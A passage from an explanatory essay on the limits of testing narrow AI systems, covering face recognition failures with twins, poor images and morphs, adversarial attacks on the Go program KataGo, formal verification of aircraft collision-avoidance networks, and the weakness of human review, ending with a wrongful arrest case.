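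These two studies used research models such as MagFace, and the leading commercial algorithms may do better. But a low error rate on aging adults is not evidence that an algorithm will work well on toddlers.

### Identical twins

A mask hides features that distinguish people. Identical twins have few such features to begin with.

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested algorithms on 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold to give one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people of the same sex in a general collection of mugshots. At that threshold, five leading algorithms matched identical twins to each other more than 99 percent of the time, and fraternal twins of the same sex 78 to 85 percent of the time. The false match rate for identical twins was therefore almost 10,000 times the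 rate the threshold was set to give.

Algorithms that had become more accurate on mugshots were no better at telling twins apart. A few had low false match rates for twins, but only because they were very inaccurate and also rejected pairs of photos of the same person. Raising the threshold enough to separate twins would reject so many legitimate users that the system would be useless.

*Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve research models on 21,120 image pairs made from photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins. Half the image pairs showed one person twice, and half showed both twins. The models got 73 to 77 percent right, where guessing would get 50 percent. They got at least 97 percent right on standard tests.

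Zang and colleagues chose their threshold using other pairs of twins, while NIST used one meant for everybody, so their much better result isn't directly comparable with NIST's. A border agency needs a threshold that works for everybody, since it usually doesn't know which travelers have a twin.

In 43 of the 80 pairs, one twin had a mole or other mark that could be used to tell the twins apart. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 viewers judged a different set of twin photographs with 93 percent accuracy on average, and often said that moles, scars or freckles had helped them. To test whether a face model also uses such marks, Zang and colleagues edited the mark out of one twin's photographs and ran the comparison again. The template barely changed, and they got the same result with two more pairs of twins.

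Training probably explains some of this. Fewer than 1 percent of the people in a typical training set are likely to be identical twins, so a network gains little by learning to separate them. Developers also flip training photographs at random to add variety, so a mole appears on the left cheek half the time and on the right cheek the other half, and its position does little to help the network identify someone. But a model retrained without flipping was 78.6 percent accurate, compared with 76.5 percent before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

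Training on more photographs of twins might help, but there may not be enough twins. Work on sunglasses and beards suggests that about 20 percent of the people in a training set need to have a feature before accuracy noticeably improves. For the large public training sets, that would mean 60,000 to 200,000 pairs of twins. Researchers also asked chatbots to draw imaginary twins, but Grok's pictures of the same imaginary person weren't similar enough when measured with a face model.

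Researchers have worked on telling twins apart since about 2010. *AHAN* (2026), which proposes a network for this task, says that no method solves the problem in all conditions. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using skin texture, which would need sharper images than most networks accept. The vendor ROC told a NIST conference that algorithms may never solve the problem and recommended relying on metadata, meaning information from outside the photograph.

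Confusing identical twins is therefore one of the best characterized failures in face recognition. Testers can predict who will be affected and almost exactly how often, but they can't yet fix the problem.

### Poor photographs

Police often have to search with whatever image a camera captured. In 2018 NIST estimated that, for at least 10 percent of images, aging or poor quality made correct matches score too low to distinguish from false ones by score alone. A year later it put the figure at no less than 5 percent. Progress since then has been uneven. In 2025 Biometric Update reported one vendor's claim that the new version of its software had cut errors by 66.6 percent in searches with side views, but by only 6.9 percent when comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs.

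The effect of any one aspect of image quality is hard to isolate in real police photographs, because a blurry picture may also be dark, old and taken from above. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, avoided this problem by generating 50,000 artificial faces. They repeatedly drew a gallery of 167 faces and a set of 167 probes from these, with about half of the probes having a match in the gallery. They then changed the probes' contrast, brightness, blur, head angle or resolution, one at a time, and searched the gallery with ArcFace at the threshold its developers recommend.

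Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were generally most common near the original quality. Sharp images seem to raise scores for strangers as well as for genuine matches, and damaging the images seems to lower both. (The paper's results contradict the statement in its discussion that false positives increase as images get worse.) Black women had the most false positives under many conditions. As quality fell, differences between groups shrank for false positives but grew for misses.

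This suggests that a blurry image is more likely to return nobody than to return the wrong person, but only if the system uses a threshold. A police search without one still returns a full list of candidates, but the right person is less likely to be on it.

The error rates themselves don't apply to police work. Britain's Police National Database is about 100,000 times the size of the experiment's gallery, and the experiment used one open-source algorithm. Each matching probe was also an edited copy of the gallery picture, so the person hadn't aged or changed expression. Cuellar and colleagues hope that police could measure an image's quality and look up the expected accuracy. That would require similar curves for the algorithm and gallery the police use, and for images with several faults at once.

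### Why equal scores can hide different behavior

A simplified example shows how two algorithms can be equally good without masks and very different with them. Suppose an algorithm scores the similarity of the eyes and the mouth separately, each from 0 to 1, and combines them:

score = w × eyes + (1 − w) × mouth

The algorithm learns the weight w from training photographs in which every face is uncovered. Two pictures of the same person get 0.8 for the eyes and 0.8 for the mouth, and pictures of two strangers get 0.2 for each. The combined score is then 0.8 for the same person and 0.2 for strangers, whatever w is. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm makes no errors at any value of w, so neither training nor testing gives a reason to prefer one value over another.

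If only one photograph shows a mask, the mouth score is 0. If both do, the covered mouths look identical and the score is 1.

| Version | Same person, no masks | Same person, one mask | Strangers, both masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.75 | 0.80 (match) | 0.60 (match) | 0.40 (no match) |
| w = 0.50 | 0.80 (match) | 0.40 (no match) | 0.60 (match) |

The first version still gets everything right. The second rejects the genuine user in a mask and accepts a masked stranger. Real networks have millions of weights, and NIST couldn't look inside the algorithms it tested, so this may not be exactly what happened in 2020. But it would produce both failures NIST found.

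*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. All of them scored about 76 percent on the standard test. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged about 20 percent, and their scores were more than ten times as spread out as on the standard test. The researchers found similar effects in medical systems, including one tested on eye scans from a type of camera that was not represented in its training data.

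Later work is more encouraging. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and unfamiliar data. On a wide range of tasks, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on unfamiliar data, in a nearly linear relationship. NIST's results on aging look similar, since more accurate algorithms tended to be less sensitive to it. But the linear pattern was weaker for some changes, such as moving to tissue slides from another hospital. Developers also have to test some models under the new conditions to find the line.

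Standard tests are sometimes a poor guide to how well a model can tell twins apart. The next table gives results from Zang and colleagues for four models with the same network design and training photographs but different training methods. ND-Twins is an older test that uses photographs from a twins festival.

| Model | Accuracy on five standard tests | Accuracy on ND-Twins | Accuracy on celebrity twins |
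|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 97.7% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| ArcFace | 97.6% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| UniFace | 97.6% | 71.7% | 74.9% |
| MagFace | 97.6% | 72.0% | 73.1% |

Nothing in the standard test results suggests that ArcFace will do so much better than the other models on ND-Twins. More surprisingly, its lead disappears on the celebrity twins. Accuracy varied by several points between subsets of each twins test, so small differences between models mean little, but ArcFace's lead on ND-Twins is large. Someone who had carefully tested all four models on one collection of twins could still have chosen the wrong model for another collection.

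### Sepsis, X-rays and storms

Narrow systems in other fields have failed in similar ways.

The sepsis model that Raji and colleagues used as an example came from Epic, a medical records company that supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When a random patient with sepsis was compared with a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays.

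Some of the gap may arise because Epic defined sepsis partly by billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Face recognition tests don't have this problem, because testers agree on what counts as the same person.

The pandemic also changed the inputs to a model used to warn of sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis.

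The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model and its definition of sepsis, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Kamran and colleagues, found that the original version's predictions were little or no better than chance when made before doctors had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from records of what doctors were already doing.

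A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on a different shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on images from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the scale used for the sepsis model, a network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

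The networks correctly identified which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. An image's source helped predict pneumonia because about 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would have scored 0.861. This method would not help predict pneumonia at Indiana, where all the images came from one source.

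Researchers now know to look for these shortcuts, but removing them in one place doesn't always help in another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied medical imaging models that relied on signs of a patient's race, sex or age. Correcting for this made error rates more equal across groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to new hospitals.

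Weather models get much better feedback than medical ones, since every forecast can be checked within days. But they have difficulty with events that have hardly ever happened. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of an AI weather model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then used each version to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

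All the versions forecast global weather about equally well on average. But the version trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It underestimated their strength, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A forecaster who looked only at average accuracy would have had no warning of this error.

When the team removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. But it couldn't extend what it had learned to storms stronger than any in its training data.

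Developers can add more data on past storms. Google DeepMind said in *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) that it had trained a cyclone model on records of nearly 5,000 storms. But no records exist for storms stronger than any yet observed, which a warmer climate could produce.

### Specify, test and repair

Defenders of narrow systems can reply that people at least know how to deal with these failures. Once masks became common, NIST could describe the change precisely, including the mask's color and how much of the nose it covered. It tested 89 algorithms within about four months, and developers had better ones by the end of the year. Sun and colleagues could remove a defined set of storms and measure the effect. When a system has one task, testers can change one condition and count the errors again.

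This is an advantage, and the mask studies are the best evidence for it. But testers have to think of a change before they can measure its effect. People wore masks in hospitals and polluted cities long before 2020, yet Ngan and colleagues knew of no earlier large, independent and public test of how masks affect face recognition. Buyers could already get the algorithms that would miss 43 percent of masked faces, and those algorithms had good test results.

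Testing also takes data and money. NIST already had millions of government photographs it could use, and few other testers do. Knott and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check NIST's secret photographs for hidden patterns, so people have to trust the agency's reputation. Public photographs are easier to check but may end up in training sets. A hospital that wants to test a sepsis model needs thousands of its own patients' records and an agreed definition of sepsis.

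Testing finds failures more reliably than developers fix them. Fixes took months for masks and years for aging, and none has worked for identical twins. Fixing one failure can also leave a related one in place. For example, algorithms that could handle one masked photograph in a comparison produced false matches when both were masked.

Operators can also stop the system from answering when conditions are unfamiliar. Software can detect a mask or reject a blurry picture, and a hospital can refuse to switch on a sepsis model until it has tested the model on its own patients. This can turn an error rate measured under certain conditions into a limit that holds in practice, because the system no longer operates outside those conditions. However, more people then need a manual check, and this approach works only for changes the software can detect. A sharp, well-lit photograph of someone's identical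 twin would pass every quality check, and so might a photograph altered by an attacker.

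## Worst cases, from deliberate attacks to formal proofs

Masks, aging and poor light cause errors without anyone intending them, but an attacker deliberately searches for an input that makes the system fail. An average error rate is almost no help in predicting whether that search will succeed.

Suppose a door camera could produce a trillion different images, and its software wrongly opens the door for a million of them. If strangers' images are like random draws from the trillion, the error rate is one in a million. But an attacker who finds one of those million images and can reproduce it will get in every time. The same is true of a rival product with only one such image, even though its error rate is a million times lower. The lower rate helps against an attacker only if it makes such an image harder to find.

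### Average, tested and proved

A claim about how badly a system can fail may be any of these:

- An average is the share of failures on inputs from some source, such as visa photographs. NIST's FMR and FNMR are averages.
- A tested worst case is the worst result that anyone has found by looking for failures.
- A proved worst case is a limit that, according to a mathematical proof, the system can't exceed on any input in a stated range.

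Let error(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(x) be the chance that x turns up. Then:

average = sum of P(x) × error(x) over all inputs

worst case = largest error(x) over all inputs in the range

The average depends on P(x), but an attacker chooses x. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it assumes future inputs will resemble the test inputs.

The worst case found by testing shows that a system can fail at least that badly, and further searching can only turn up worse failures. A proof sets a limit on how badly the system can fail.

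### Blended photographs

A face morph is one photograph blended from two people's faces. If it ends up in a passport, both people may be able to travel on it, because the picture looks enough like each of them to pass checks by border officers and face recognition software. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, say that nobody knows how common morphs are. The known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration checks.

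Better face recognition hasn't solved this problem. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page reports the share of morphs that match both people when the threshold gives an FMR of one in 10,000. In May 2026 NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers, including Idemia and ROC. Their algorithms' miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart may also solve the morph problem.

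In the meantime, agencies can use separate software to detect morphs. Some detectors check only the suspect photograph for traces of blending. Others, called differential detectors, compare it with a photograph known to be genuine, such as one from a border gate.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that early single-photo detectors generally missed more than 88 percent of morphs when set to wrongly flag one genuine photograph in 100. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5 percent of the morphs in one collection. The same university had developed the technique used to make those morphs.

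Detectors have improved a lot since then, but they still do best on morphs made with software whose output was in their training data. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best single-photo detectors could catch up to 100 percent of those morphs, again with 1 percent false alarms. Detection could fall well below 40 percent on morphs from other software. A forger chooses the software, so an agency can't count on the higher figure.

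The best differential detectors caught 72 to 90 percent of morphs, whichever software had made them. Ngan and Grother explain that these detectors usually use face recognition technology to compare identities, so they depend less on the traces that particular software leaves.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when morphs are rare. In her 2026 talk, Ngan described a leading differential detector that catches about 72 percent of morphs and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine photographs. If 100,000 travelers passed through gates that use it and ten carried morphed passports, the detector would flag about seven of the ten and about 1,000 honest travelers. Ngan suggested that agencies could begin by running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

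Ngan and Grother say agencies can significantly reduce the threat by controlling how the photograph is taken. If an official takes every passport photo, applicants can't submit an altered one.

### Masks and pictures held up to a camera

Someone can also try to fool the camera itself, for example with a silicone mask or a picture of another person. This is called a presentation attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 detectors from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine images. They tested all the detectors on impersonation, where an attacker poses as someone else, and 27 of them also on evasion, where people try to avoid being recognized as themselves.

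The table shows the best results for impersonation, with each detector set to flag 1 percent of genuine images by mistake.

| Attack | Photographs of the attack | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 1,119 | 7% |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 619 | 13% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. In the evasion test, the lowest miss rate for type 4 attacks was 62 percent.

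No single product performs as well as the table suggests, because different detectors had the lowest miss rates for different attacks. Most detectors did much worse, and only a small percentage showed notable ability. For every kind of impersonation attack, combining the scores of four of the more accurate detectors worked better than using the best single detector.

The miss rate of zero is also uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 207 photographs is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4 percent, even if the photographs were independent.

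A more basic problem is that nobody can list every attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom describe the tools as "an open-ended set" that depends on the attacker's effort and ingenuity. Public sources had already described all the attacks in their test, so developers could have prepared for them. The test also left out attacks that bypass the camera, as well as detectors that use special sensors or ask the user to blink or turn, which might do better.

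Researchers keep finding attacks outside the standard tests. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, found that one kind of disturbance could raise the FNMR to 100 percent. Such an attack locks out genuine users rather than letting impostors in, but a test limited to masks and pictures would not have revealed it.

### The Go champion that weak players could beat

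Cameras, lighting and people all vary in face recognition, so defenders of narrow systems could call it a messy case. The board game Go has none of this variation. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The rules are short and complete, and the winner is never in doubt.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo, released in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The researchers estimated that with a search of about 4,000 steps per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

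Researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

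The researchers then repeated the attack on the repaired version and found a worse weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

The new opponent also beat KataGo without the added rule:

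| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games at 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A ranking by average strength would put KataGo far above this opponent and would not show that KataGo loses to it.

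People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. Other players have used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

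### A known game and an unnoticed weakness

KataGo's failure can't be put down to blurry inputs, use on the wrong task or a badly set threshold, which are the usual explanations when a narrow system fails. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied with it for about three years, and as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these weaknesses.

Self-play didn't prepare KataGo well enough for rings of stones, even though its opponent, KataGo itself, was trying to win. KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn how to handle them, and what it learns about other large groups doesn't carry over well enough. There are a huge number of possible ring positions, and any one attacker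 probably finds only a few of the many weaknesses among them.

This is a serious problem for the view that a closed task makes a system's failures easy to know. People knew everything about the game and could examine every part of the program, yet they didn't know about a failure that an amateur could exploit until somebody built a program to look for it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Training their second opponent took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, and required a copy of KataGo to practice against. An attacker who gets only three attempts at a door with a face recognition lock has a much harder job, unless they can get a copy of the software and practice elsewhere.

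### Repairs that didn't last

A narrow system's failures might still be manageable if developers could fix each one permanently. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only 32 steps per move.

The rule of three would put that opponent's true win rate below about 6 percent, but this bound applies only to the opponent as it was tested. After the researchers trained it further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 steps per move.

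Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly by training new opponents against each. The first was the extra training on ring positions, which KataGo's developer had continued. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original design.

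| Defense | Search steps per move | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the opponents in the table still used rings, with variations that a human could easily handle. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness that did not involve rings. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions would then stop it from taking a stone back. An opponent that exploited this won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps.

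The defenses did increase the computing needed for attacks. Against the version trained in nine rounds, one new opponent used less than 5 percent as much computing as that version's training had taken. It won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But building that collection would take a lot of computing, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them in their nine rounds.

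Something similar happened with a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers, a very different narrow system. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training against an attacking program cut successful attacks at the network's weakest point by 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacking program then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

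### Proofs about aircraft

A proof can sometimes rule out undiscovered weaknesses, which testing can't do, so some plans for safe AI rely on provable guarantees. The best-known example for a neural network involves a narrow system that helps aircraft avoid each other.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers built an early prototype from 45 small neural networks, which take in a few numbers about the speed and course of the aircraft and any other aircraft nearby. The output is either "clear of conflict", meaning that the aircraft can stay on course, or advice to turn.

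Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of these networks. For example:

- If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is always "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is close enough and on a collision course, the advice is never "clear of conflict".

These proofs cover every combination of numbers in the stated range, including combinations nobody has tried. If a proof is correct, no attacker can find a counterexample within that range.

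A small invented network shows how anyone can check infinitely many inputs. The networks in ACAS Xu use units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Suppose a network takes one number, x, and computes

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. Each ReLU either passes its input through or gives zero, so there are four cases:

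| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Possible x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes x | Gives zero | 0 to 2 | x, so at most 2 |
| Gives zero | Passes −x | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Passes x | Passes −x | Only 0 | 0 |
| Gives zero | Gives zero | Only 0 | 0 |

Within each case the network is a linear formula, which computers are good at solving. The output stays within the limit in every case, which proves the claim for every number in the range.

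The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each added ReLU, so n ReLUs give up to 2^n cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limits how large a network such methods can handle.

Reluplex avoids most of the cases. It looks for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the property. It starts by allowing ReLU values that don't match their formula, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and many ReLUs don't matter. If no counterexample can exist, the property is proved. This let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so they expect some networks to take impractically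 long to check.

A proof, like a statistical test, can bound a system that nobody fully understands. Katz and colleagues call the structure of large networks "incomprehensible to humans", but their method doesn't require understanding it, because it treats a network as a list of formulas to check.

The proof was possible because the network has only a few inputs, each with a clear meaning. An engineer can define "far away" as a distance greater than some number, and "collision course" by directions and speeds. Having few inputs also helps keep the network small. The proof still doesn't guarantee that aircraft won't collide. Separate evidence is needed for risks such as faulty sensor readings, an unexpected turn by the other pilot, or a network that correctly avoids advising "clear of conflict" but then advises a turn in the wrong direction.

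### From aircraft to images

A network that processes images takes many more inputs than ACAS Xu does. Even a face image shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers, three for each pixel. Researchers are still extending Reluplex to such inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026), published nine years after the original proofs, adapts it to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images. The paper cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique "holds potential for verifying real-world DNNs" (deep neural networks).

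Size isn't the only obstacle. To prove something about an image network, people first have to say which images the proof covers and what the right answer is. One common solution is to start from a particular image and consider all small changes to it. For an image x and a small number ε, the property is:

if no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε, the network gives the same answer for x′ as for x

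Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind for certain ACAS Xu inputs, and *DeepSafe* (2017) used Reluplex to look for more. A similar proof for a face matcher would rule out attacks that make tiny changes to the pixels of that photograph. It would not cover a second photograph of the same person, because a slight turn of the head changes many pixels by much more than a small ε. It also wouldn't show that the original answer was right, since a matcher could mistake one sister for another in the original photograph and in every slightly altered copy.

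A border agency wants a guarantee like "the gate never opens for anyone except the passport's owner". Proving it would require a formula, in terms of pixels, that covers every possible photograph of the owner, in any light, at any age and with any expression, and no photograph of anyone else. Nobody can write that formula. If they could, they could use it to recognize faces instead of the neural network. Using a second network to define "the same person" doesn't solve the problem, because that network could make errors too.

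For some pairs of people, such a formula may not exist. Identical twins could produce photographs with almost the same pixels, and the right answer would depend on which twin stood in front of the camera. A morph combines two people's faces, so there is no single answer to whose face it shows.

Losing a game of Go is precisely defined, but there are roughly 10^172 possible positions, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues say that perfect play is out of reach in a game this complex. Proving a worst case requires both a precise definition of failure and a way to cover every input. Both were available for a few properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For KataGo there is only the definition, and for face matchers there is neither.

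Engineers can still prove some properties of the ordinary software around a face matcher. For example, they could prove that a gate never opens when the score is below the threshold, or that it always calls an officer after three failed attempts. The second rule limits an attacker's attempts at that gate, even though nobody can prove that the first attempt will fail.

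## What happens when people act on a match

When nobody can guarantee that a face matcher's answer is right, its owner can have a person review the answer before anyone acts on it. British police rely heavily on this safeguard when they search the Police National Database. A trained operator checks the candidates, and an investigator should find other evidence before acting on a match.

Alerts from live street cameras also go to a person, the officer on the spot, who decides what to do and needs reasonable grounds before making an arrest.

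When tests showed that the database's algorithm was biased, the Home Office said police were "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public". That is a claim about a bound, since it means that the software makes mistakes but people will stop them from doing harm.

### Checks that fail together

An invented example shows how much the outcome of a search depends on reviewers and investigators. Police run 1,000 searches for suspects who aren't in the gallery, so every search returns a list of strangers. Reviewers wrongly pick someone from 200 of the lists. Investigators look for other evidence and clear 95 percent of those 200, and police arrest the remaining ten, who are also innocent.

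Now suppose the investigators are busy and skip the extra work in half of the cases. They arrest all 100 people they didn't check, plus five of the 100 they did:

wrongful arrests with every case checked = 200 × 0.05 = 10

wrongful arrests with half the cases checked = 100 + (100 × 0.05) = 105

The algorithm, the gallery and the reviewers are as good as before, but there are ten times as many wrongful arrests, and nobody could have predicted the increase by testing the algorithm.

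Extra checks also help less when they fail for the same reason. If the software returns a stranger as a possible match because he looks like the suspect, the same resemblance can mislead the reviewer and lead a witness to pick the stranger's photograph out of a lineup. The detective's three pieces of evidence then all depend on one resemblance. Bank records or phone locations are better checks because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

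According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, police officers have sometimes made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's match.

### Why reviewers get the hardest faces

Most pairs of strangers are easy to tell apart, but a reviewer rarely sees those pairs because a search returns the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect. If one photograph in a million showed a stranger who could fool a careful reviewer, a gallery of 1,000 photographs would probably contain none, while the roughly 19 million photographs in the Police National Database would contain about 19. A good algorithm would probably put some of those 19 near the top of the list.

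The Federation of American Scientists considers it insufficient for a human simply to confirm the software's results. The software is often more accurate than people, and it makes its errors on difficult cases, so people may be unable to correct them.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find the right person in candidate lists produced by a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than 50 percent of the adult faces and more than 60 percent of the children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes.

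Specialists can make the software's results more accurate. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) reports a test that used 20 difficult pairs of photographs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, the median student scored 0.68, the median forensic examiner 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Combining specialists' judgments with the algorithm's gave the best results. But the examiners had up to three months to study the 20 pairs, while British police run about 25,000 searches a month.

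A reviewer who knows the software's answer may also be swayed by it. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw an earlier verdict, "same" or "different", which they were told came from a computer or from another person. The verdict moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source they were given. It changed how much resemblance they needed before they called a pair a match. They were still just as good at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones, so they hadn't stopped looking at the faces.

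Police could hide the scores and shuffle the candidates before a reviewer sees them. This might reduce the effect but couldn't eliminate it, because the reviewer knows the software chose everyone on the list.

These experiments measure only face comparison. A reviewer's mistake needn't lead to an arrest if the investigator carries out the rest of the investigation.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars in a series of bank frauds in North Dakota. Investigators ran a face recognition search, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. TechSpot reported that the match was a mistake and that Lipps was jailed for six months (*Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*).

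In July, US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children. Prosecutors charged her with eight felonies. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog, because she couldn't pay her bills from jail.

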